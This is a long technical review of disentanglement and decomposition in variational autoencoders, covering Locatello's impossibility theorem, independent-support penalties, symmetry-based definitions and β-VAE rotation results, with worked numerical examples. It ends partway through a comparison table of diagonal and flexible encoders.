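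If two factors are uniform between 0 and 1 and have values 0.50 and 0.84, the corresponding normal values are 0 and 1. Replacing these normal values with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, gives 0.71 and −0.71, which convert back to 0.76 and 0.24. If the first factor rises to 0.84 and the second stays the same, both new variables change, to 0.92 and 0.50. The diagonal code for shape positions was independent only if the positions were Gaussian, but this construction works for any continuous distributions. Infinitely many rotations and reflections are suitable, so there are infinitely many such codes.

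Now suppose a decoder turns the original factors into images. A second decoder could convert the new variables back into those factors and then apply the first decoder. The two models would generate every image with the same probability, so no amount of unlabelled data could distinguish them. A code that is disentangled with respect to one model's variables must be entangled with respect to the other's. A disentangled model fits only as well as the best entangled ones when the factors are independent, and fits worse than they do when the factors are correlated but the prior is independent.

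Locatello and colleagues conclude that learning disentangled codes without supervision is impossible unless the method has an inductive bias, meaning that it favours some solutions over others, and that bias suits the data. Their theorem covers only independent priors, but in the longer version of the paper, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, they expect a similar result for other priors. Changing the prior therefore doesn't necessarily avoid the problem, though some structured priors narrow the possible solutions when combined with further assumptions about the model.

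### How much did the choice of method matter?

The theorem does not rule out success in practice, because real methods and datasets may have suitable biases. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. They compared six VAE-based methods, each with six regularization strengths and 50 random seeds, while keeping the network architecture and other training settings the same. They scored the models on six disentanglement metrics.

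No method was consistently best, and the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in scores on average. The method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. A run with poor settings could therefore outscore one with good settings because of its seed.

The team also found no reliable way to choose a good model without labels. Reconstruction error, total correlation and other measures that need no labels were not consistently related to disentanglement. The team then tried choosing settings by their score in one run and reusing them elsewhere. On a new run with the same dataset and metric, the chosen settings did at least as well as a random choice 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when both the dataset and the metric were different.

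The methods made the dimensions of sampled codes less dependent on each other. But users normally take the mean of the encoder's distribution as the representation, and with most methods the total correlation of these means rose as regularization became stronger. One likely reason is that independent noise in each dimension can mask dependence between the means. A low total correlation during training therefore does not show that the representation people use has independent dimensions.

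Locatello and colleagues also tested the common claim that disentangled codes let later models learn from fewer examples. They trained classifiers to predict the true factors from each code, then compared accuracy after 100 labelled examples with accuracy after 10,000. The classifiers did not reliably learn more efficiently from codes with higher disentanglement scores. This is weak evidence against disentanglement itself, since few of the models were reliably disentangled and the team did not test other possible benefits, such as interpretability.

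### Does encoder noise solve the problem?

Mathieu and colleagues accept the theorem but dispute what it implies for VAEs. Two models can generate the same images with equal probability and still get different scores in training, because a VAE does not maximize that probability directly. For each image x, its objective equals

log p(x) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

where p(x) is the probability that the model assigns to the image, and p(z|x) is the exact distribution of codes that could have produced it. Locatello's construction makes the first term equal for both models. The second term can differ, because an encoder with a limited form may approximate one model's exact distribution better than the other's.

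Noise also makes some codes more useful than others. Since the decoder receives a slightly different code for the same image each time, training favours placing similar images near one another. Mathieu and colleagues argue that VAEs therefore tend to learn smooth, simple codes rather than complicated ones. They give the example of an encoder with equal noise in two dimensions and a prior that is much wider in one of them. The wider dimension has room for more distinguishable values, so it will tend to hold a more important source of variation. They make an exception for the isotropic Gaussian prior, which is the same in every direction, so rotated versions of a code can still score equally well in training.

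This is a good reason not to treat all the codes in Locatello's construction as equally likely to emerge from training. But the preference comes from restrictions on the encoder. If the encoder were flexible enough to match the exact distribution for both models, the second term would be zero for both and the models would tie again. The restrictions are therefore an inductive bias of the kind Locatello and colleagues said was necessary. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) also allows that some models may naturally settle on the true factors.

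The bias may also favour the wrong code. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, found that the factors in standard datasets happen to change the images in ways that suit the directions that VAEs are biased towards. They altered each image slightly to disturb this pattern while preserving the true factors exactly. The leading VAE-based methods then failed to disentangle the factors, while a non-VAE method performed as well as before. This suggests that VAEs had succeeded partly because of how the benchmark images were made.

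Mathieu and colleagues say that the meaning of a dimension with more information is not completely arbitrary, but that the dimension need not be a true factor. They leave open when we should expect a VAE to recover the true factors, and their definition of decomposition does not refer to true factors.

### Labels and paired images

Many researchers still try to separate factors but no longer require independence, or they allow some supervision, or both. A little supervision can make a large difference. Träuble and colleagues took models that had entangled size and viewing angle and used linear regression to predict the two factors from the two dimensions that mixed them. With labels for 100 images, the entanglement score at the strongest correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.17. With 10,000 labels, it was 0.15. The correction failed in some other cases, such as when a factor like colour had no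 natural order.

They also trained models on pairs of images that differed in only one factor, without labelling which one. The training method estimated which code dimensions the two images shared and made their encodings match in those dimensions. The models often achieved perfect disentanglement scores, even though the pairs preserved the correlation in the data. Neighbouring video frames of a moving robot arm could supply such pairs, but pairs that differ only in an attribute such as a person's sex may be impossible to obtain.

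### Independent support

Another response is to require only that every combination of factor values be possible, even if some occur more or less often than they would under independence. The support of a distribution is the set of values that can occur. Dimensions have independent, or factorized, support if any value of one can occur with any value of the others. In the cow and camel example, the obvious code meets this condition because a few cows stand on sand.

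Wang and Jordan derived the condition from a causal definition of disentanglement, in which features may share a hidden common cause but must not cause one another. They proved that disentangled features have independent support if the common cause never makes any value of a feature impossible. For continuous features with a limited range, independent support means the possible codes fill a rectangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

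In their example, one feature ranges from 1 to 2 and another from 0 to 2. If a code uses the sum and difference of these features, a sum of 4 requires both features to equal 2, so the difference must be 0. When the sum is 2.5, the difference can be anything from −0.5 to 1.5. The range of one dimension therefore depends on the value of the other, which is a sign that the code mixes the features. This holds however strongly the features are correlated, as long as every combination can occur.

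But independent support does not rule out every entangled code. Fully independent dimensions always have independent support, so the code for animals and typical backgrounds also meets the condition. The condition removes the penalty on the obvious code but gives no reason to prefer it. Wang and Jordan proved that codes with independent support are unique up to reordering the dimensions and transforming each one separately, but only under further assumptions about how smoothly and consistently one code can turn into another. They corrected an earlier version of the theorem after other researchers found a counterexample.

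Roth and colleagues turned the condition into a training penalty. For each pair of dimensions, their method lists every combination of the values observed in a batch of images. The penalty is the largest distance from any of these combinations to its nearest observed pair. If the observed pairs are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the missing combination (1, 0) is a distance of 1 from the nearest pair, so the penalty is 1. Adding an image with the code (1, 0) would reduce it to zero. Considering dimensions two at a time is more realistic than considering them all together, because a dataset of practical size can't contain every combination of many factors.

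They trained models on correlated images, tested them on uncorrelated ones and reported median scores on Eastwood and Williams' disentanglement metric, here on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Correlation in training | Shapes3D: β-VAE | Shapes3D: β-VAE with support penalty | dSprites: β-VAE | dSprites: β-VAE with support penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 91.2 | 32.2 | 49.9 |
| One pair of factors | 71.6 | 80.9 | 9.5 | 19.7 |
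| Two pairs | 55.6 | 67.6 | 7.5 | 17.3 |
| Three pairs | 37.1 | 47.9 | n/a | n/a |
| One factor with all others | 38.0 | 63.5 | 11.4 | 15.8 |

The penalty helped in every case, but scores remained below those that models achieved on uncorrelated data. The penalty also helped when the factors were independent, so tolerating correlation does not explain all of its benefit.

Wang and Jordan tested whether a similar measure could distinguish correlated true factors from artificially entangled versions of them. On dSprites, it identified the disentangled code in 98% of cases, while total correlation did so in 16%, much worse than guessing. The test suited their measure because the entangled codes came from polynomial transformations, which tend to bend a rectangular support into another shape.

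Independent support is the wrong goal when some combinations of features are impossible. Wang and Jordan note that whether an animal is a rabbit affects whether the background can be the sea, so they count the two features as entangled. Moustaches and gender present the same problem in their face data. A person might still want separate dimensions for these features, but a penalty based on support would discourage a code that represents them accurately.

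### Symmetries instead of statistics

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) defines disentanglement by how a code changes when something in the world changes. In its example, an object on a grid can move horizontally, move vertically or change colour, and each property returns to its starting value after enough steps. These changes are symmetries because they leave the object's identity the same. A code is disentangled if it divides into parts such that each kind of change affects only one part. This definition does not depend on how often different combinations of properties occur in a dataset.

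Each part may have more than one dimension. If the grid has eight columns, a code can use two numbers to represent the horizontal position as a point on a circle. Moving the object one column to the right turns the point by 45° and leaves the rest of the code unchanged. A code that is incomplete in Eastwood and Williams' sense can therefore still count as disentangled.

The definition also implies that some factors cannot be separated. Turning an object 90° about one axis and then 90° about another gives a different result if the order is reversed. Rotations in three dimensions therefore cannot be split into independent rotations about three axes, so a disentangled code must represent them together in one part.

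However, Higgins and colleagues define disentanglement only relative to a chosen division of the possible changes. In the cow and camel example, if the basic operations are changing the animal and changing the background, the obvious code is disentangled and the code for typical backgrounds is not. But one could equally choose changing the background alone and changing both together. In the code for typical backgrounds, the first operation changes only whether the background is typical and the second changes only the animal, so that code becomes the disentangled one.

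Higgins and colleagues call some divisions more natural than others and suggest that an agent could discover the natural ones by acting in the world, but they leave the method to future work. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) argues that such interaction is necessary. Higgins and colleagues' definition avoids the problem of correlated data, but someone still has to supply the structure or a way to find it.

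### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work still mostly aims to separate factors but rejects unconditional independence as a goal. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) introduces a method that combines parts of different images' codes and favours codes that produce valid combinations. On Shapes3D, its score on Eastwood and Williams' metric fell only from 0.84 to 0.80 when three pairs of factors were correlated in training. Roth and colleagues' support penalty with a β-VAE scored 0.48 on the same metric, also with three correlated pairs. The comparison is rough because the models differ in other ways and the newer result rests on three random seeds, but it shows that correlated factors can still be disentangled.

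*Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) studies models trained with labels for each attribute. Forcing the representations of correlated attributes to be independent makes them lose information, so the method requires independence only among examples with the same attribute value. In the cow and camel example, the number for the animal must carry no further information about the background once the animal is known. The obvious code meets this condition without losing information. But suppose the label "cow" covers two breeds, one usually on grass and the other usually on sand. A representation that recorded the breed would still be correlated with the background among cows, so the condition could remove information about breed. The method is designed to avoid such losses by discovering these hidden groups during training.

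In *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues (2025) also criticize independence assumptions that do not reflect how the data arose. They aim to separate what stays the same across conditions, such as different patients or treatments, from what is specific to each condition. Their method, DisCoVR, reconstructs the data from both parts of the code so that neither becomes uninformative, and uses a structured prior to reinforce this. It requires a condition label for each example, but not a complete list of true factors or a separate dimension for each factor.

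## What does decomposition require of a latent space?

Mathieu and colleagues neither assume independence nor try to list the true factors. Instead, the designer chooses a structure and describes it in the prior. A VAE's latent space is decomposed, in their sense, if it meets two conditions:

- **Overlap:** the encodings of different data points overlap to an appropriate degree, so that the range of codes that can represent one data point is neither too small nor too large.
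- **Match to the prior:** the aggregate encoding, q(z), matches the prior, p(z), which expresses the chosen structure.

The structure could be clusters, sparsity, a hierarchy or independent groups of dimensions. Disentanglement, in the sense of independent dimensions, is a special case where the prior is a product of separate distributions. Mathieu and colleagues also let designers require a match with true factors where they can justify it.

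### Four data points on a line

An invented example shows the effect of overlap. Four equally common images each show a square in a different column, numbered 1 to 4. An encoder maps them, in column order, to one-dimensional Gaussians with means −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 and standard deviation σ. The table shows the mutual information between image and code, the error rate of a decoder that picks the most likely image, and the KL divergence of the aggregate encoding from a standard normal prior.

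| Noise (σ) | Information (nats) | Wrong guesses | Mismatch with prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.39 | almost none | 1.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 24% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 72% | 47.8 |

With σ = 0.05, the code is a lookup table that identifies the image almost perfectly. Its mutual information with the image is about ln 4, or 1.39 nats, the most possible for four equally likely images, although Mathieu and colleagues write that the codes in such a table convey little information about the data. The positions of the codes have no meaning, because the decoder learns which image to output at each of four isolated spots and would do equally well if the images swapped places.

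With σ = 10, using the code is barely better than blind guessing, which would be wrong 75% of the time. The mismatch is large because the noise is far wider than the prior. In a real VAE, the pull towards the prior would keep σ near 1, and the information would disappear because the means moved together.

With σ = 0.5, the code loses some detail but preserves the order of the images. If a code is exactly 0.5, the probability that it came from the image in column 3 is 79%, compared with 11% for each neighbouring column and 0.03% for column 1. More than 99% of wrong guesses are off by a single column.

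This favours encoders that place similar images next to each other. If the encoder instead puts the images in the order 2, 4, 1, 3, it makes no difference with σ = 0.05. With σ = 0.5, the average squared error in the guessed column rises from 0.24 to 1.34, because neighbouring codes now represent squares two or three columns apart.

In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) gave this explanation of how overlap organises a latent space. They trained models on images of a blob that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread the two factors over four dimensions, and in some places a small change in the code made the blob jump. A β-VAE with β = 150, which had much stronger pressure towards overlap, used two dimensions, and small changes in the code moved the blob only slightly.

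Mathieu and colleagues give no formula for the appropriate level of overlap, but they say it depends on the noise in the process that generated the data and on the size of the dataset. On the line, for example, if there were 40 images evenly spaced between −1.5 and 1.5, an image with noise of 0.5 would have about a dozen neighbours within one standard deviation, instead of none.

### What counts as similar?

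Overlap preserves only the similarities that the reconstruction term measures. The calculation above measured mistakes in columns, whereas a VAE for images usually compares pixels. *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (Michlo, Klein and James, 2022) introduces a dataset called XYSquares to show the difference. Each image contains three coloured squares, 8 pixels wide, which move on a grid with steps of 8 pixels. A square's old and new positions never share a pixel, so moving it one step changes as many pixels as moving it seven. Mistaking one position for another therefore adds the same reconstruction error however far apart they are, and training does not favour putting the positions in order.

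A β-VAE and a method that learns from pairs of images both disentangled this dataset very poorly. Scores improved when Michlo and colleagues made the squares move in smaller steps, so that neighbouring positions shared pixels. Scores also improved on the original images when the team added an error term computed on blurred copies, in which even distant squares overlap. Neither change altered the underlying factors. Making neighbouring codes meaningful to a person therefore requires both an appropriate level of noise and a loss that treats as similar the images that a person would.

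### Why both conditions are necessary

A latent space can match its prior and still be useless. An encoder that returns the prior for every image matches it exactly, but its codes contain no information about the images. Another encoder could scatter thousands of images at random across the prior and give each a very narrow distribution. The aggregate encoding would closely resemble the prior, but neighbouring codes would represent unrelated images.

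Suitable overlap also does not produce the chosen structure. Suppose the designer wanted two clusters in the example with σ = 0.5. The density of the aggregate encoding varies by only about 5% between −1.25 and 1.25, so the codes form one broad hump with no gap.

### Why mutual information is only a partial measure

The amount of information in a code does not always track overlap. In the example, it falls as the encodings spread into one another, but Mathieu and colleagues give two counterexamples, both of which need an encoder more flexible than a Gaussian.

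In one, the encoder mixes the prior with a uniform distribution on a tiny ball around each data point's mean:

q(z|x) = λ × (uniform on the ball) + (1 − λ) × p(z)

On the line, the ball is a very short interval. A code from the interval identifies the image, and a code from the prior carries no information about it, so the mutual information is about λ × 1.39 nats. Setting λ to 0.61 gives 0.85 nats, the same as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5. But each image's codes now overlap equally with those of every other image. The decoder is as likely to confuse column 1 with column 4 as with column 2, so arranging the columns in the order 2, 4, 1, 3 works as well as the correct order. Mutual information can be the same whether an image's codes overlap a lot with those of a few others or a little with those of many.

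The other counterexample is an encoder whose distribution has a thousand peaks scattered through the latent space. On the line, this could be a thousand copies of the arrangement with σ = 0.5, placed 100 units apart, with the encoder choosing a copy at random for each code. The choice of copy is unrelated to the image, so the information is still 0.85 nats. But each image occupies a thousand separate regions, so two codes 100 units apart may represent the same image and two codes 1 unit apart different ones.

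Mathieu and colleagues consider mutual information a good measure of overlap when the encoder has a single peak and a fixed shape, as a Gaussian does, and Euclidean distance suits the prior. Most VAEs meet these conditions. They leave a more general definition of overlap to future work, noting that it matters for flexible encoders.

Later experiments also show that a representation can carry less information about its inputs without forming tighter clusters. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (Adilova, Petzka and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple Gaussian model of labelled data in which information about individual inputs falls either when the noise grows or when the encodings within each class move closer together, but only the second change produces tight clusters. Across about 500 trained networks, lower information did not reliably mean tighter clusters,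 and under some training settings the relationship reversed. These networks were classifiers, so the result applies only indirectly to VAEs.

### Has anyone since defined overlap?

There still seems to be no general definition, but researchers have used more detailed measures. Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett (2024), in *Comparing the information content of probabilistic representation spaces*, calculate the Bhattacharyya coefficient for each pair of data points:

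BC = ∫ √(q(z|x₁) q(z|x₂)) dz

The coefficient is 1 if the two encodings are identical and 0 if they share no codes. A table of the coefficients for all pairs shows which data points overlap, whereas mutual information gives only a total. Murphy and colleagues tested the measure on 64 data points placed in nine artificial latent spaces. They trained classifiers to identify a data point from a sampled code, and the pattern of confusion closely matched the coefficients.

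Applied to the line, the measure exposes one of the counterexamples but not the other:

| Encoder | Information (nats) | BC, one column apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Tiny ball mixed with prior | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Thousand copies | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The coefficients show that the ball encoder confuses all the images equally. They don't reflect the thousand copies, because the integral adds up shared probability wherever it lies. Cutting a latent space into pieces and moving them around changes neither the coefficients nor the mutual information. A general definition would therefore also have to account for distance.

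Murphy and colleagues designed the coefficients to compare models, and they do not say how much overlap is appropriate. In one experiment, they combined several flawed one-dimensional codes for colour hue into one two-dimensional code. When they maximised only the mutual information between the new code and the old ones, the encodings scattered and did not overlap. Measures that also corrected for the total information in each code preserved the relationships between similar hues.

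*Exploring Image Generation via Mutually Exclusive Probability Spaces and Local Correlation Hypothesis* (2025) also measures overlap pair by pair, but treats it as a source of error. It derives a lower limit on a VAE's reconstruction loss from the total overlap and the differences between training images. The loss can't reach zero while encodings overlap, so minimising it pushes their means apart. The encodings then tend towards a lookup table unless another term opposes this.

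### An objective with two weights

Mathieu and colleagues propose training a VAE to maximise the following quantity, averaged over the data:

E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − α D(q(z), p(z))

The first two terms are those of the β-VAE. The reconstruction term favours narrow, separate encodings, while the β term usually makes them broader and increases their overlap. D measures the difference between two distributions, and the α term rewards an aggregate encoding that resembles the prior. Narrow encodings can satisfy this term if their aggregate matches the prior.

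Mathieu and colleagues leave the choice of D open because the difference is hard to estimate reliably. They acknowledge that Kumar and colleagues considered a similar extra term in 2017.

The weights do not separate the two conditions completely. The β term already penalizes both the information in the code and the mismatch between the aggregate encoding and the prior. With σ = 0.5 on the line, the average KL divergence is 0.943 nats, of which 0.845 is information and 0.098 is mismatch. If D is the same KL divergence, the total penalty is

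β × information + (α + β) × mismatch.

Raising β from 1 to 4 multiplies both penalties by four. Raising α from 0 to 10 while β stays at 1 multiplies the penalty on mismatch by eleven and leaves the penalty on information unchanged. The α term therefore lets a designer push for a closer match without also pushing the code to carry less information. Mathieu and colleagues argue that β mainly affects overlap in the usual Gaussian models because of the shape of the prior and encoder.

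### Why put the structure in the prior?

FactorVAE uses a standard prior and adds a separate penalty to encourage independence. Mathieu and colleagues prefer to express structure in the prior, partly because a VAE generates new data from codes drawn from it. If only a penalty on the encodings imposed the structure, those codes would lack it.

Suppose a penalty arranges the codes in two equal clusters, centred on −1.5 and 1.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, but the prior is a standard normal distribution. About 55% of the codes drawn from this prior would fall between −0.75 and 0.75, a region that contains only 0.6% of the training codes. The decoder would have been trained on few codes from that region, so more than half of the generated images might be poor. A prior with the same two clusters would avoid the problem.

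Mathieu and colleagues also want to keep the encoder, decoder and data consistent. If a model reproduces the data distribution perfectly, and its encoder gives the exact distribution of codes for each image, then the aggregate encoding must equal the prior. A penalty that pushes the aggregate encoding away from the prior must therefore worsen the model's fit or the encoder's accuracy. A prior is also flexible enough to describe dependencies among many variables, including hierarchies.

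These arguments are weaker against a penalty on dependence between latent dimensions than against other penalties. The standard normal prior already has independent dimensions, so FactorVAE's penalty is compatible with its prior. The case for a structured prior is strongest when the designer wants something other than independence, such as clusters.

Describing a structure in the prior doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it. *On Incorporating Inductive Biases into VAEs* (Miao et al., 2021), which shares all four of the 2019 paper's authors, calls changing the prior a "surprisingly ineffective" way to impose structure. Its method instead passes Gaussian codes through a function that builds in the structure, and uses that function in both encoding and generation. This changes how a match is reached but still makes the structure part of the generative model.

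### Is the choice of structure subjective?

Mathieu and colleagues call decomposition "inherently subjective", because designers choose a prior to suit their intended use or the features they hope to find. They say disentanglement is just as subjective, because a researcher who asks for independent dimensions has also chosen a structure. Researchers who don't treat this as a choice may make unintended assumptions.

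Michlo and colleagues extend the point to true factors. A researcher can describe colour by red, green and blue components or by hue, saturation and brightness, and can merge several factors or split one. A benchmark's list of factors reflects these choices, even if its disentanglement scores look objective.

But some choices of prior are more testable than others. Choosing a prior with four clusters because a tissue sample should contain four types of cell is a hypothesis that the data may count against, while choosing sparse codes because they are easier to read is a preference. Even a preference has consequences that don't depend on the designer's opinion. In the cows and camels example, an independent prior made the model put cows on sand too often.

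### Does the definition exclude enough?

A definition this broad may exclude too little. Someone could train any VAE and then declare its aggregate encoding to be the desired prior, which would make the match perfect. They could also call whatever overlap the model happened to have "appropriate", because the term has no fixed value.

In the four-image example, the orders 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 4, 1, 3 have exactly the same aggregate encoding and total overlap, so they meet both conditions equally well, even though only one preserves the order of the columns. That order may score better on the training objective, as the squared-error calculation showed, but the advantage comes from the reconstruction term and is not part of the definition.

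Narrower definitions exclude more codes but assume more about the data. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) characterises factors by how they act on the data, rather than by whether they are statistically independent, and examines when a model must recover them up to natural ambiguities. This approach rules out many codes that decomposition would allow, but it assumes that the factors are continuous and that each can vary freely, at least slightly, from any point. Shape in dSprites does not fit because it has only three separate values.

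The best reply to the objection is that designers should specify the prior and the acceptable overlap before training. The conditions then rule out many encodings. If the target is two clusters, for example, they rule out the four overlapping encodings on the line and any encoder that returns the prior for every image. Independence, likewise, becomes a test only once someone has chosen it as the target.

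This reply deals with priors chosen after the fact, but not with the scrambled order. To rule out scrambling, a designer must also require that overlapping encodings belong to similar data points, and must say what counts as similar. Decomposition is therefore best understood as a template for definitions, and a latent space can be tested against it only after the designer has filled in these details.

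## How much structure does the β-VAE impose?

Mathieu and colleagues claim that β mainly affects overlap, and they support this with a theorem about the β-VAE objective. They also prove that under the usual isotropic Gaussian prior, rotating a model's codes does not change the value of this objective. But the rotation result assumes a more flexible encoder than most VAEs have, which limits what it implies in practice.

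### A sharper prior and noisier codes

Theorem 1 in Mathieu and colleagues' paper rewrites the β-VAE objective as that of an ordinary VAE with a different prior and an extra term. It uses the entropy H of an encoding, which measures how widely its codes spread. The KL divergence from the prior is

KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) = −H − E[log p(z)]

so the β-VAE objective equals

E[log p(x|z)] + βH + E[log p(z)^β].

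The function p(z)^β is not a probability distribution, because it does not integrate to 1. Dividing it by its integral, F, gives a distribution f(z). Splitting βH into H and (β − 1)H then gives

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ f(z)) + (β − 1)H + log F.

The first two terms are the ordinary VAE objective with f as the prior, and log F is a constant. When β is above 1, f is a sharper version of the original prior. With β = 4, a code with half the peak density under the original prior has a sixteenth of the peak density under f. The entropy term rewards noisy encodings. By itself, it would spread the codes over an ever larger space, but the sharper prior counteracts this.

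With a Gaussian prior, sharpening changes only the scale. If the prior has variance 1, f is a Gaussian with variance 1/β. Multiplying every code by √β restores the original prior, and the networks can absorb this change in the encoder's last layer and the decoder's first. The KL divergence stays the same because both distributions stretch equally. Up to this rescaling and a constant, a β-VAE with a Gaussian encoder therefore has the ordinary VAE objective plus

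½(β − 1) log |S(x)|

where S(x) is the covariance of the encoding and |S(x)| is its determinant. For a diagonal encoder, the determinant is the product of the variances.

A one-dimensional encoding with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25 has a divergence of 1.04 nats from a standard normal prior, so the β-VAE penalty at β = 4 is 4.17. Doubling the codes gives a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, for which the ordinary VAE penalty is 0.82. The original 4.17 is the sum of this penalty, an entropy term of 2.08, and a constant 1.27 that is the same for every encoding. After rescaling, β doesn't change the penalty on the mean and only increases the reward for noise, and hence for overlap between encodings.

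A larger β isn't always better, because it can make encodings overlap too much. Mathieu and colleagues note that treating a rescaled network as equivalent to the original assumes suitable changes to the training settings, because the two don't learn at the same rate.

Other priors may change shape as well as scale. A Student-t distribution resembles a Gaussian but has heavier tails, which become lighter as a parameter ν increases. Raising the density of a Student-t with ν = 3 to the fourth power and normalizing gives a rescaled Student-t with ν = 15, which is much closer to a Gaussian. Increasing β would therefore lighten the heavy tails that distinguish this prior from the usual Gaussian.

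### Rotating the codes

Theorem 2 concerns the isotropic Gaussian prior. If R is a rotation, the rotated encoder replaces each mean μ with Rμ and each covariance S with RSRᵀ, and the new decoder reverses the rotation before producing an image. The reconstructions are therefore the same. The KL divergence is also the same, because rotation doesn't change the prior, so the original and rotated models get the same score for every value of β.

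A 45-degree rotation mixes two dimensions the way the diagonal code mixes horizontal and vertical position. If one dimension tracks a shape's size and the other its horizontal position, after the rotation increasing one dimension makes the shape grow and move left, and increasing the other makes it grow and move right.

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, also prove that the objective is invariant to rotation, without claiming the result as new. Mathieu and colleagues add that rotated dimensions can be strongly correlated. Such correlation is less of a concern in a fully trained model. Kalinin's *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences* (2026) shows that if the encoder can have any covariance, the aggregate encoding at an optimum has variance 1 in every dimension and no correlations. Rotation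 preserves both properties, though the rotated dimensions may still be dependent.

### What a diagonal encoder rules out

Theorem 2 allows an encoding to have any covariance. Most VAEs instead use a diagonal encoder, whose noise is independent across dimensions, and rotating a diagonal covariance usually makes it non-diagonal.

Suppose the exact distribution of codes for an image is a Gaussian with independent dimensions and variances of 0.01 and 0.25. A diagonal encoder can match it perfectly. After a 45-degree rotation, each dimension has a variance of 0.13, and the two have a covariance of magnitude 0.12, a correlation of about 0.92. The distribution then occupies a thin, slanted band, which a diagonal encoder can't match. The encoder's best fit has a variance of about 0.019 in each dimension, because wider noise would put too many codes outside the band.

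The KL divergence of this fit from the exact distribution is 0.96 nats. An ordinary VAE's objective equals log p(x) minus that divergence, so the rotated model scores 0.96 nats lower on this image, although it generates images just as well.

Kalinin gives a general formula for this cost. If P is the inverse of the exact covariance, the cost is half the sum of the logarithms of P's diagonal entries minus half the logarithm of its determinant. Here both diagonal entries are 52 and the determinant is 400, so the cost is ½(2 ln 52 − ln 400), or 0.96. The same formula shows how the cost depends on the angle and on the ratio between the original variances:

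| Larger variance ÷ smaller | Cost at 15° (nats) | Cost at 30° | Cost at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.21 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 25 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

If the variances are equal, the noise is the same in every direction and there is no penalty for rotation. Kumar and Poole (2020) show in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* that this is the only case in which a diagonal encoder allows every rotation. If all the variances differ, the encoder allows only reordering the dimensions or flipping their signs. When the variances are nearly equal, the penalty for rotation is so small that training may not reliably find the best axes.

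Kumar and Poole tested this on 4,000 artificial data points, each generated from two latent variables, one with twice the effect of the other. As the training objective improved, models with diagonal encoders converged on a single set of axes, apart from reordering and reflection.

### Which axes does the restriction favour?

The decoder's Jacobian is a table of how each pixel responds to a small change in each code dimension, with one column per dimension. Rolínek and colleagues show that diagonal noise favours columns at right angles to one another, so that each dimension changes the image in its own direction in the space of possible pixel changes.

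Noise in a dimension causes a reconstruction error roughly equal to the noise's variance times the squared length of that dimension's column. Reducing the noise lowers this error but increases the KL penalty. Rolínek and colleagues therefore fix the total penalty, which fixes the product of the variances, and look for the rotation with the least error. With two dimensions, this rotation minimises the product of the column lengths. Rotation leaves the area of the parallelogram formed by the columns unchanged, so the product is smallest when the columns meet at right angles.

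They illustrate this with a decoder that turns two numbers, x and y, into three outputs: 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. Its columns have squared lengths of 50 and 3, so the error is 50 times the variance of x plus 3 times the variance of y. If the product of the variances is 1, the smallest possible error is 24.5, which occurs when x has much less noise than y. After a 45-degree rotation, the squared lengths become 30.5 and 22.5, and the smallest error rises to 52.4. The original columns are not quite perpendicular. A rotation of about 5 degrees in the right direction would make them perpendicular and reduce the smallest error to 23.2.

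The proof treats the decoder as linear around each code and assumes that every dimension either has collapsed or has little noise. In Rolínek and colleagues' experiments, the simplified divergence based on this assumption stayed within 3% of the true one for at least 90% of training.

*Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (2019) proves that a VAE with a linear decoder and a diagonal encoder recovers the data's principal components at its optimum. These are perpendicular directions chosen one after another, each to capture as much of the remaining variance as possible.

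Kumar and Poole derive a more general relation between noise and the decoder. When the pixels have Gaussian noise of variance 1, the best covariance for an encoding is approximately

(I + JᵀJ/β)⁻¹

where J is the Jacobian and I is the identity matrix. With β = 1, variances of 0.01 and 0.25 correspond to perpendicular columns with squared lengths of 99 and 3. After the 45-degree rotation, both columns have a squared length of 51 and lie only about 20 degrees from parallel. Restricting the encoder to a diagonal covariance pushes the decoder away from such columns.

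The relation also applies to other restrictions on the encoder's noise. If the encoder allows correlated noise only within certain groups of dimensions, the decoder's columns tend towards right angles with columns from other groups, but not with those in their own group. Kumar and Poole observed this pattern in many models trained on images of handwritten digits. A designer can therefore impose some structure through the encoder's noise as well as through the prior, an option that is not part of decomposition's two conditions.

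### Removing the restriction

If the diagonal restriction causes the alignment, more flexible encoders should get lower disentanglement scores. Rolínek and colleagues compared β-VAEs that had diagonal encoders with ones that allowed any Gaussian covariance. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, replaced the diagonal Gaussian with a normalizing flow, an invertible network that reshapes simple noise into a more complicated distribution. The scores below all run from 0 to 1:

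| Experiment | Score | Diagonal encoder | Flexible encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolínek and colleagues, dSprites | Based on mutual information | 0.33 | 0.12 |
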